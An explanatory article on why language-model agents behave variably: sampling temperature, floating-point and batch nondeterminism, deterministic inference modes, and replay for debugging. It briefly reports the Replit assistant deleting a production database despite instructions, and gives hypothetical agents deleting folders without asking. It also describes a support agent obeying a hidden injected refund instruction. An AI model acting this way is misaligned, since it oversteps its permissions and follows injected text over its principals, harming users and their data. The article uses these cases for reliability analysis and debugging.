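# Random Sampling and Unpredictable Behavior in Language Model Agents

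## What is the difference between random output and unpredictable behavior?

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a database and reading their results until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to modify code, manage databases and do multi-step office work. People complain that the same agent, given the same instructions, does different things from one day to the next. They also make a similar-sounding complaint, that an agent does something nobody expected. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

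The Monday-and-Tuesday complaint is about random output, while the database complaint is about unpredictable behavior. Developers often respond to both by lowering the model's temperature setting. This can remove the randomness without making the behavior any easier to predict, because of how a model produces a single word.

### From scores to text

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short pieces of it: a common word, part of a rare word, a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Write $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, and the probability of token $i$ is

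$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ stretches or shrinks the gaps between them. The exponential then makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. The odds between two tokens with logits $z_i$ and $z_j$ are $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, so halving the temperature squares the odds.

Suppose an agent is about to write a command, and there are only three possible next tokens: "list" with a logit of 2, "move" with 1 and "delete" with 0.

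| Temperature | "list" | "move" | "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula would divide by zero in the bottom row, where the temperature is zero. By convention, software takes the token with the highest logit instead, which is called greedy decoding. The formula approaches the same result as $T$ shrinks. Temperature changes how often the model samples the lower-ranked tokens, but the order of the three tokens is the same in every row.

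At temperatures above zero, a program chooses the word by generating a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, it writes "list" if the number falls below 0.67, "move" if it falls between 0.67 and 0.91, and "delete" otherwise. The number is pseudo-random. It comes from a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random, so someone who has the seed can predict the number. The blog post *LLM randomness part1* (2025) notes that machine learning uses pseudo-randomness throughout, and that anyone who controls the seed and the rest of the setup can reproduce the results.

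Developers can't always change the temperature. Real Python reports that some current models reject any value but the default, and that Anthropic's API accepts only 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a similar error from a smaller GPT-5 model, which rejected 0.2. Developers can't turn off random sampling in such models by setting the temperature to zero. Even where zero is allowed, an older Anthropic reference page warned that results would not be fully deterministic, for reasons that lie in the arithmetic and the servers.

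### From text to actions

A model's text can't change files on a disk by itself. The scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, instructions and memory, carries out the actions that the text requests. It sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model then produces text that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a search command and a folder. The scaffold extracts the request, executes it, and appends the tool's result to the earlier text. The model then computes logits again on the longer text. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the last action. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results.

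Small chances compound in the loop because each sampled token becomes part of the input for all later draws. In a run with twenty choices like the one in the table, at temperature 0.5, the top token has a probability of 0.87 each time, but only about 6 percent of runs would take it all twenty times. Fewer than one in two hundred pairs of runs would agree at every choice. Much of that disagreement is only in wording, but when one run draws "list" and another draws "delete", the two agents' disks have different contents from then on.

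### Two definitions

Sampling randomness is the variation between runs that comes from drawing tokens at random from the model's probabilities. It is a property of the decoding and does not depend on who is observing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* uses a coin to show that chance belongs to the process and not to the outcome. A coin lying heads up may have been tossed or placed that way, and you can't tell which by looking at it. Similarly, a deletion in a trajectory may have come from a 9 percent token that happened to be sampled once, or from a token that would be sampled in every run, and the command would look the same in both cases.

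An agent's behavior is unpredictable to an observer when that observer, with the information they have, cannot foresee what the agent will do. The philosopher Antony Eagle gives a precise version of the general idea in *Randomness is Unpredictability* (2005). In his account, a prediction function takes the state of a system, as far as the predictor can make it out, and a length of time, and returns probabilities for what comes later. An event is unpredictable for someone if their confidence in it stays below 1 after they have used all their current evidence and the best prediction function available to them. This can happen even in a system that involves no chance, because they cannot observe the state finely enough, cannot carry out the computation, or have a theory that leaves out the relevant detail.

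Eagle's example is the statistician Ronald Fisher's tea experiment. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenters give her eight cups, four of each kind. The same order of cups must be random to her but known to the experimenters, because they need it to score her answers.

A commercial server can be deterministic and still seem unpredictable to its users. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a server that processes many people's requests together, where the number of requests can slightly alter the calculations behind each answer. The server always gives the same output for the same full set of requests, but each user sees only their own, so to them the answers vary.

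Eagle would go further and treat randomness as a special case of unpredictability, so that a draw would be random for people without the seed but not for people with it. For agents, it seems better to keep the two words separate, because a developer can often turn off random sampling, but no setting gives people the knowledge they need to predict what the agent will do.

Eagle's account also fits software awkwardly because it sets aside the option of running a system and observing what it does, which Eagle calls "prediction by cheating". With an agent, this method is easy and legitimate. The developer can copy the agent into a sandbox, a closed environment where nothing of value can break, and watch how it behaves, but still has to think of the right input to try.

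### Four small cases

Take a developer who has built an agent to tidy project folders and has tried it once on each of fifty folders.

An agent's output can be random even when the behavior its developer cares about is predictable. Suppose an agent needs to find a settings file and picks one of two search commands at roughly even odds. Neither command changes anything on the disk. Read literally, Eagle's definition makes the choice of command unpredictable, since its probability is well below 1. But predictability depends on how specifically the behavior is described. Even without knowing which command the agent will run, the developer can predict with great confidence that no file will go missing.

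On a nearly full disk, the same agent almost always asks before it removes anything, but about once in five hundred runs it samples a token that begins a delete command. A developer who ran fifty trials most likely never saw this happen, so the agent is random and, for this developer, unpredictable. If a colleague measures the rate and shares it, the developer still can't say which run will go wrong, but can plan for the loss, because an agent that does five hundred such runs a day will delete something about once a day.

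Next, the developer switches to greedy decoding, which we assume works perfectly. The agent's behavior is now deterministic and predictable, because on any of the fifty folders it lists the contents and then asks what to do every time, as it did in testing.

The last case also uses greedy decoding. This agent deletes, without asking, any folder whose name ends in a date followed by the word "old". None of the fifty test folders had such a name, and nobody has tried one. The agent would delete such a folder with probability 1, but the developer could repeat all fifty tests a thousand times each without discovering this. The agent's behavior involves no randomness, yet it will surprise the developer. If someone told the developer the rule about names, the behavior would become predictable, even though the agent had not changed.

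### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians and engineers already separate these cases as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough about it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to these terms for machine learning. The usual test is whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the textbook example of aleatoric uncertainty, a model predicting a fair coin flip. No further context or training data will support a better forecast than 50 percent.

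There is a formula for the split, which Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, take from earlier work by Depeweg and colleagues. Let $y$ be the outcome and let $\theta$ stand for the possible descriptions of the system that the observer still considers plausible. Then

$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(y \mid \theta)\right] + I(y;\theta)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the observer knew which description was true. The second term, the epistemic part, is the mutual information, or how much the observer would learn about the outcome by finding out which description was true.

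Two agents illustrate the formula. Agent A decides whether to delete a certain folder by a random draw, and the developer knows that the probability of deletion is one half. Agent B uses greedy decoding and either always deletes the folder or never does, and the developer thinks the two are equally likely. In both cases the developer puts the probability of a deletion at 50 percent, and the total uncertainty is one bit. The uncertainty about agent A is entirely aleatoric, and a thousand sandbox runs would only confirm the probability the developer already knows. A single run would remove the uncertainty about agent B, which is entirely epistemic, by showing whether that agent deletes the folder.

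Much of the literature doubts that this distinction is clean. Agent B has the same structure as an example that Kirchhof and colleagues use against the standard definitions, a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to "always" and "never". Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining descriptions disagree must call this learner's uncertainty maximal. Those who measure it by how many descriptions remain must call it close to minimal, since only two are left. Those who measure it by distance from the training data would say it depends. The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report work by Mucsányi and others in which estimators for the two parts, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which suggests they are hardly measuring different things.

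The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty may not exist in the world at all. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on risk in engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. On this view, a sampled token is aleatory for a customer who sends requests over the internet and epistemic for an engineer who could look up the seed. A committee on earthquake hazards, quoted in a National Academies review, went further and held that leading thinkers such as de Finetti recognize, conceptually, only one kind of uncertainty. Philosophers still argue about whether an outcome that prior conditions fully determine can be a matter of chance. Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, presents a new argument that it cannot, along with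 ways to resist it. If the argument holds, a seeded draw involves no chance in the strict sense, because the seed determines it.

The distinction between irreducible and reducible uncertainty is less clear for agents that can ask questions. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a chatbot that receives a vague request. Its uncertainty is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but reducible given that it could ask a follow-up question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies at least three other sources of uncertainty in agents that don't fit cleanly into either category. The paper still finds the distinction useful because the two kinds call for different actions. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user, while a gap in knowledge is a reason to look something up or defer.

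That practical reading is probably all a developer needs. The developer can ask whether another run on the same input would change what this observer expects, and whether a run on a new input would. Both questions have answers regardless of what one thinks of the labels, and the answers differ for agents A and B. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms, as long as whoever uses them states a definition and a purpose.

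### When the agent can delete things

For much work, the difference hardly matters. If a draft comes out badly, the user can run the agent again, whether the cause was bad luck or a blind spot. A destructive action loses data or state and is hard or impossible to undo, so the user can't simply try again. Some agents also have destructive permission, meaning access rights that let them take such actions without a person's approval, so a sampled token can lead to a loss before anyone can intervene.

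Success rates do not help much in making this distinction. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same few tasks and the other fails at random, and that accuracy counts an unintended delete statement in a database the same as a harmless sorting error. They therefore score consistency across runs and predictability separately. By predictability they mean whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, which is narrower than whether a developer can foresee its behavior. They also keep safety out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would still have a good average.

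Suppose a developer finds a deletion in a trajectory and responds by setting the temperature to zero. If "delete" had the lowest logit, as in the table, its probability for that input falls from 9 percent to zero. If it had the highest logit, its probability rises from 67 percent to 100 percent. The developer can find out which case applies by checking the logits, if the provider shows them, or by running the input again. But they can't check a folder name that nobody has thought to try, and they can't tell from the temperature setting which token would rank first.

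## Why do runs differ even at temperature zero?

Greedy decoding always picks the same token when the logits are identical, but runs at temperature zero still differ because the logits can vary. When a server computes them twice for the same text, the results can differ in the last few digits, which occasionally changes which token ranks first. An agent's environment also changes between runs, so the model may receive different text.

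### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which is accurate to between two and three decimal digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can hold is 1.0078125, so any result between those two has to round up or down.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how rounding makes the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depend on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

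$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078125 \qquad (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1$$

Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, which means that grouping the same numbers differently can change the total. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

A model's layers mostly multiply matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Each entry in the product is a sum, often of thousands of terms, so every logit depends on a huge number of sums.

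### Why the order changes

Servers usually run models on GPUs, chips with many cores that calculate in parallel. To keep the cores busy, a server processes several people's requests together as a batch. Small programs called kernels divide the additions among the cores. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each core complete sums. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split a single sum among several cores and add up their subtotals at the end. The same numbers are then added in a different grouping, so the rounding differs.

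A script from Thinking Machines shows that batch size can change the result of a matrix multiplication. It computes one row of the result alone and then again in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two versions differ by as much as 1,669. The script exaggerates the error by using large numbers whose positive and negative products mostly cancel. But the discrepancy is the same every time, so the calculation isn't random.

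The batch size varies with how many other people are using the server at that moment. Servers with other kinds of chips have the same problem.

### How one token changes the text

These rounding errors usually have no effect, because the top token is far more probable than any other, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues describe a model that answered the same question twice with greedy decoding. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the model wrote a different word. The probabilities had moved by about three percentage points. That is a large shift for rounding errors, but they accumulate as a model computes.

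After that word, the model computes its logits from two different texts, and the later differences can be much larger than any rounding error.

Thinking Machines measured how much runs differ on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The company asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, limiting each answer to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have diverged many more times later, because the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times.

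Two runs are more likely to diverge on longer answers because each token is another chance to differ. Suppose the chance of diverging is 1 in 1,000 at each token. The runs would match on a whole 1,000-token answer about 37 percent of the time, but on a 10,000-token answer less than once in 20,000 times. The real chance varies from token to token, but *LLM Stability* (Atil et al., 2024) reported the same general pattern. According to Yuan and colleagues, it found that consistency fell as outputs grew longer.

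Agents produce long outputs, and a changed word in a command can also change what the tool returns. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that coding agents' single-run benchmark scores had standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points even at temperature zero.

### The dispute over the cause

Many engineers attribute the variation to parallel threads, but Horace He of Thinking Machines says this explanation misses the main cause. A GPU's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, and if each one adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it is done, the order of additions is random. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Horace He quotes it without naming them.

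Both sides agree that rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition, but they disagree about what changes that order. If the cause were threads finishing in a different order each time, repeating the same calculation on the same GPU should give different results. Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical results. Some kernels do add subtotals in the order they arrive, but according to He, the computation from text to logits typically uses none of them. There is usually enough work to give each core its own sums, and a kernel that does split a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

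He also wrote kernels that group the additions the same way for every batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Together with the repeated multiplication, this result makes a strong case that batch size is the main cause. It would not settle the dispute alone, because a fixed order would also eliminate any race between threads.

The experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't contradict this, because they compared different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and types of GPU, all of which can change the order of additions without any race. Racing threads still contribute to the differences in some setups. One example involves LoRA, a method of customizing a model with a small set of extra weights. In vLLM, a widely used program that serves models, one LoRA step adds its subtotals in the order they arrive unless the user turns on a special mode, according to the documentation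 page *Batch Invariance*.

### Precision, hardware and reasoning models

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the numerical errors affect results on benchmark problems. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of which were reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They ran each model with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

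Accuracy varied most in one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations. The two ordinary models had standard deviations below 2 points. The 9-point figure is easy to overinterpret because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer shifts the score by more than 3 points. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

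The texts varied far more than the scores. On over 90 percent of the MATH500 problems, the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere between configurations. On AIME'24, the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with roughly 120 to 210 for the non-reasoning models. Part of that difference arose because the setup allowed reasoning models 32,768 tokens per answer and the others 2,048. But reasoning models also seem more prone to flips, because their top two tokens are often almost equally likely.

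Higher precision removed nearly all of the variation, with only 2.2 percent of the MATH500 answers diverging in FP32, a 32-bit format. The order of additions still matters in FP32, but each rounding error is about 65,000 times smaller, so it rarely exceeds the gap between two tokens' scores. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. This method used 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 percent.

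They also found that four GPUs tended to produce more numerical variation than two, and small batches more than large ones. They did not test very large models, which may behave differently. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that driver versions and library updates can also change low-level results, so even a developer who controls the batch size may get different answers after routine maintenance.

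### Deterministic modes and their cost

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests share its batch. Attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, is the hardest step to make batch-invariant. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250, with the number of groups depending on how much work the GPU has. The Thinking Machines kernel uses groups of a fixed size, such as three of 256 and a remainder of 232, so the boundaries are always in the same places.

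This makes the server slower because the fixed grouping is often not the fastest. In a separate speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its standard kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after Thinking Machines improved the attention kernel.

SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, adopted the same approach within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode was about 34 percent slower on average. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, and the deterministic mode never more than one. Users can also set a seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable even above temperature zero.

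Even so, LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. One reason may be that it slows requests for everyone who shares the server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56 percent. Their alternative checks the output with a fixed calculation and goes back to correct it where necessary. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding batches to a repeatable shape so that the server can keep most of its fast kernels.

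By September 2026 it was clear that batch-invariant kernels aren't always enough to make runs identical. Servers also process long prompts in pieces. If a server can process 8,192 tokens at a time and two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, it may process all of one prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the other. Where it splits the second prompt then depends on the length of the first, which may be another user's. Servers also store intermediate results to avoid processing the same opening twice, and delete them when memory runs short.

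This happens constantly with agents because the scaffold sends the growing history back to the model after every tool call. The server may still have its stored results from the previous call, or it may have to process the whole history again.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deterministic modes remain deterministic under such changes by computing the logits for the same text in two ways and counting how often the results matched exactly. The table shows the counts for vLLM with the same attention software throughout.

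| What differed between the two computations | Llama 3.1 8B, standard mode | Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant mode | Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| Size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Whether the model was reading the tokens or writing them | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
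| Whether the server reused stored results | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

On Llama, SGLang's deterministic mode also matched every time with one kind of attention software, but with another it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and writing. On Gemma, all four deterministic configurations of the two programs failed some comparisons of every kind. These failures are less serious than they look, because a tiny difference in the logits often leaves the text unchanged. vLLM still labels its mode as beta, and its list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. A developer who turns the mode on for an unlisted model may not get fully deterministic results.

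Qin and colleagues built a server called Vosti, with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and stored results do not affect the logits. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. So far it runs only on a single GPU, and the proofs do not guarantee the same logits on different hardware or with a different compiler.

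It also doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. In some designs, a sub-network accepts only a limited number of tokens from each batch, so other people's requests in the same batch can change the calculation itself as well as its rounding.

### What hosted services offer in late 2026

Developers who run their own models can use these modes. Those who pay for access to a company's model depend on what the company offers, and several leading models now have limits on changing the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter from any request in which a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and two related settings. With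 these models, sampling randomness presumably remains in every run, in addition to any numerical differences.

OpenAI also used to encourage repeatable sampling with a seed, but its reference page *Create chat completion* now marks the seed parameter as deprecated. The page promises only a "best effort" to make sampling repeatable and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It refers users to a fingerprint in each response that helps them notice when OpenAI has changed the system behind the model.

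Companies that still offer temperature zero describe it differently. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* calls the responses "mostly deterministic" and warns of small variations, but Cohere's *Temperature* says zero "will always yield the same output". That would be true only if Cohere's servers computed exactly the same logits every time, so the sentence probably describes only the sampling step.

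A request for temperature zero may not reach the model. Agno, which makes software for building agents, found that its code treated a temperature of 0 for Claude models as unset and used the default of nearly 1. It announced a fix in *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026). OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that temperature settings for Claude Opus 4.7 "will be ignored". In both cases the developer sees no error and might blame rounding for differences that come from ordinary sampling.

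### Variation from outside the model

Even a deterministic server is guaranteed to produce the same output only for the same input, and an agent's input includes whatever its tools return. A search engine may rank pages differently from one day to the next. A command may print the current time or the name of a randomly named temporary file. These differences change the model's input and can lead to a different next step.

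Timing can also make runs differ. If the scaffold stops any command after 60 seconds, a test suite that needs 58 seconds on a quiet machine may run out of time on a busy one. The agent then reads an error message instead of a list of passed tests, and may start trying to fix code that already works. In some benchmarks, another language model plays the customer, and its replies can also vary between runs, so the agent has to respond to different messages.

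The model can change between runs. OpenAI lists the name "gpt-4o" alongside three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. A developer who requests the undated name lets OpenAI choose the version. Requesting a dated name keeps the version the same, but the hardware and software that run the model can still change.

Computing resources can also affect what an agent achieves. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that infrastructure problems kept OpenAI from running 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent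 of the time.

ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the same work, describes how the effect changed across six configurations. Giving agents up to about three times the resources that the tasks specify mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agents' ability. Beyond that, extra resources let agents solve problems that they could not solve before. For example, the same decision to install a large software package can lead to a solution on a machine with plenty of memory but crash a smaller machine and make the run fail.

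## What would perfectly deterministic decoding guarantee?

If engineers removed all the numerical variation, a server would return the same bits whenever it received exactly the same request. A developer could then reproduce anything the model had written, but would know no more than before about how the model would respond to new requests, which agents send all the time.

### The guarantee

Qin and colleagues, who built the Vosti server, give a formal definition of deterministic inference. It fixes a configuration: the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that affects the computed values. Two requests must then produce identical logits and tokens if they have the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, which includes any seed. If one run stops early, its output must match the beginning of the other's. Write $W$ for the configuration,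 $x$ for the prompt and $s$ for the sampler state, and the output is

$$y = F_W(x, s)$$

Nothing else may affect $y$, including other users' requests and whatever the server happens to have in memory.

Because $s$ is part of the input, the definition also covers sampling at higher temperatures with a fixed seed. But the seed alone isn't enough. SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference* explains that a seed takes effect even when the server's deterministic mode is off. The seed then fixes the random number but not the probabilities. If the number is 0.67 and rounding moves the boundary between "list" and "move" from 0.6701 to 0.6699, the model writes a different word.

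A "fixed configuration" is narrow. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes a chosen request repeatable by always giving it the same position and dimensions within a batch. The guarantee holds for one combination of hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size, and the researchers check each combination before relying on it. They need to check because, on one type of GPU, the default attention software gave different texts for the same prompt even when the server processed that prompt alone. At the 280th token, a logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to swap the top two tokens. So batch size can't be the only cause of variation on every machine.

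Qin and colleagues point out that the definition also doesn't require the output to be correct. A server with a bug that always dropped the last line of the prompt would still satisfy it.

| Claim | Does bitwise determinism guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| The same prompt and seed give the same output on the same setup | Yes |
| A developer can reproduce a recorded failure | Yes, if the tools' replies are also the same |
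| If the output changes, something in the input or setup has changed | Yes |
| The output stays the same after a hardware or software update | No |
| Similar prompts get similar outputs | No |
| An agent takes the same actions when it repeats a task tomorrow | Only if it receives exactly the same text at every step |
| A greedy answer shows what the model would do when sampling | No |
| The output is correct or safe | No |

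### Replay, debugging and regression tests

The guarantees are especially useful after an accident. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder. The developer can give the model the same text and get the same delete command, then remove one sentence from the instructions and try again. If the command disappears, removing that sentence made the difference, at least for this input, whereas without determinism the command might have disappeared by chance.

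On ordinary servers, the arrangement of a batch can change a model's tool calls as well as its wording. Qi and colleagues ran 188 queries from a benchmark of function calling, in which the model has to name a tool and supply its inputs. Rearranging the batch changed the call for two queries. That is only about 1 percent, but a developer could waste a day investigating one of them.

Replay can also help find the step that caused a failure, which may come well before the harmful command. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then calls the refund tool. The call only carries out the decision from the step before. Shah's software restores the exact state before a given step, samples that step again from the model, and lets the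 agent continue. It repeats this many times and counts how often the run still ends badly.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a redraw still makes a measurable difference to the outcome. The software found the right step in artificial examples where Shah had planted the cause, but it does not cover tools with real side effects.

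This method needs exact replay to restore the earlier state and then random sampling to explore the alternatives. Under perfect greedy decoding, a redraw would return the same action every time, so the developer couldn't use it to learn how important the step was. The developer would have to force a different action or edit the text instead, and Shah's software supports both.

The other main benefit is exact regression testing. A developer stores the outputs for a set of inputs, rewrites part of the scaffold in a way that should not change them, and compares the new outputs with the stored ones. Any difference is an effect of the rewrite. Even *Stochastic CHAOS*, which argues against deterministic inference as a general goal, calls bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging and regression testing. These tests are less useful for changes that are meant to affect the text. An improved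 prompt may alter the wording of every answer, and an exact comparison would flag them all without showing which differences matter.

Replay also depends on accurate records. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, advises developers to save both the settings they asked for and the settings the software actually sent. In that paper's experiments, the logs for Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, but the requests omitted the temperature, so the models ran at the provider's default.

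### Similar inputs can get different outputs

Determinism does not guarantee that a small change in the input will make only a small change in the output, though people tend to expect it to. A hash function, which turns a file into a short code, is deterministic, yet changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated code. Programmers use hash functions because they have both properties. Language models are far less sensitive to small changes, but determinism does not make them so.

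A model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) added tiny amounts to these numbers and measured the effect on the model's final internal state, from which it computes the logits. They used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in 32-bit precision.

Islam and colleagues describe three regimes, depending on the size of the change to the embedding. Below a threshold that depends on the input, rounding removes the change and the result stays identical to the last bit. In the second regime, which they call chaotic, slightly larger changes survive rounding, and the model's layers amplify them together with the rounding errors, so the result varies erratically. When the change is much larger, the model's real response outweighs the rounding errors, and the size of the effect depends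 on which direction the embedding moved in, as the mathematics of the model would predict. Higher precision moves the boundaries between the regimes but does not remove them.

The researchers then tested whether the erratic regime could change the chosen token. They started from the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its embedding until the top two tokens had almost equal logits. They then varied the embedding along two directions, in steps of $10^{-10}$ up to $10^{-8}$ either way, and recorded which token had the higher logit at each of the roughly 40,000 points in the resulting grid.

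If the model responded smoothly, a fairly clean border should divide the points where one token wins from the points where the other does. A single straight border across a grid of that size would separate fewer than 1 percent of neighboring points. Instead, 15.4 to 16.3 percent of neighboring points had different winners, depending on the pair of directions, and the grid broke up into roughly 800 regions. A deterministic server would always give the same token for a given point, but it could still give the other token for the point next to it.

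The 16 percent figure comes from one prompt, at a tie that the researchers constructed, so it does not mean that 16 percent of small changes to a prompt alter the answer. They note that the top token would normally have a clear lead. On ordinary prompts, the gap between the top two logits averaged between about 0.5 and 1 and hardly shrank under tiny changes. Editing a prompt also cannot produce a change as small as $10^{-10}$, because replacing even one token changes the embedding by far more. Islam and colleagues suggest that this instability explains failure rates of 23 to 31 percent that others reported for teams of agents, but their own experiments involved no agents.

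The experiment does show that determinism won't make a close decision stable. A long answer contains many decisions, and some of them will be close. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied the effect of small changes over a whole answer by running a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) with greedy decoding from slightly different versions of the same prompt's embedding. The changes had a total size of a few ten-thousandths, still far smaller than the change from replacing a word.

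About 90 percent of the pairs of runs followed the same pattern. At first, both runs produced identical text and differed only in the model's internal numbers, where the difference sometimes shrank. Then they chose different tokens and separated quickly. Nobody could have predicted the split by comparing the early parts of the two answers.

To find out how the difference survives for so long, Jaca and colleagues limited how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they stayed together because the altered prompt fell outside the window after the model had written enough identical text. With long windows, they diverged, but later than with very short ones. An agent's scaffold usually keeps the original instructions and all earlier tool results in context,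 so a small difference near the start can still affect the run many steps later.

The word "chaos" is a little strong for this evidence. In physics it implies that small differences grow exponentially at a measurable rate. Jaca and colleagues found sudden jumps that an exponential curve fits poorly, and they say the rate can't be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete. The results on diverging texts also come from a single small model, and texts that diverge can still lead to the same answer or action.

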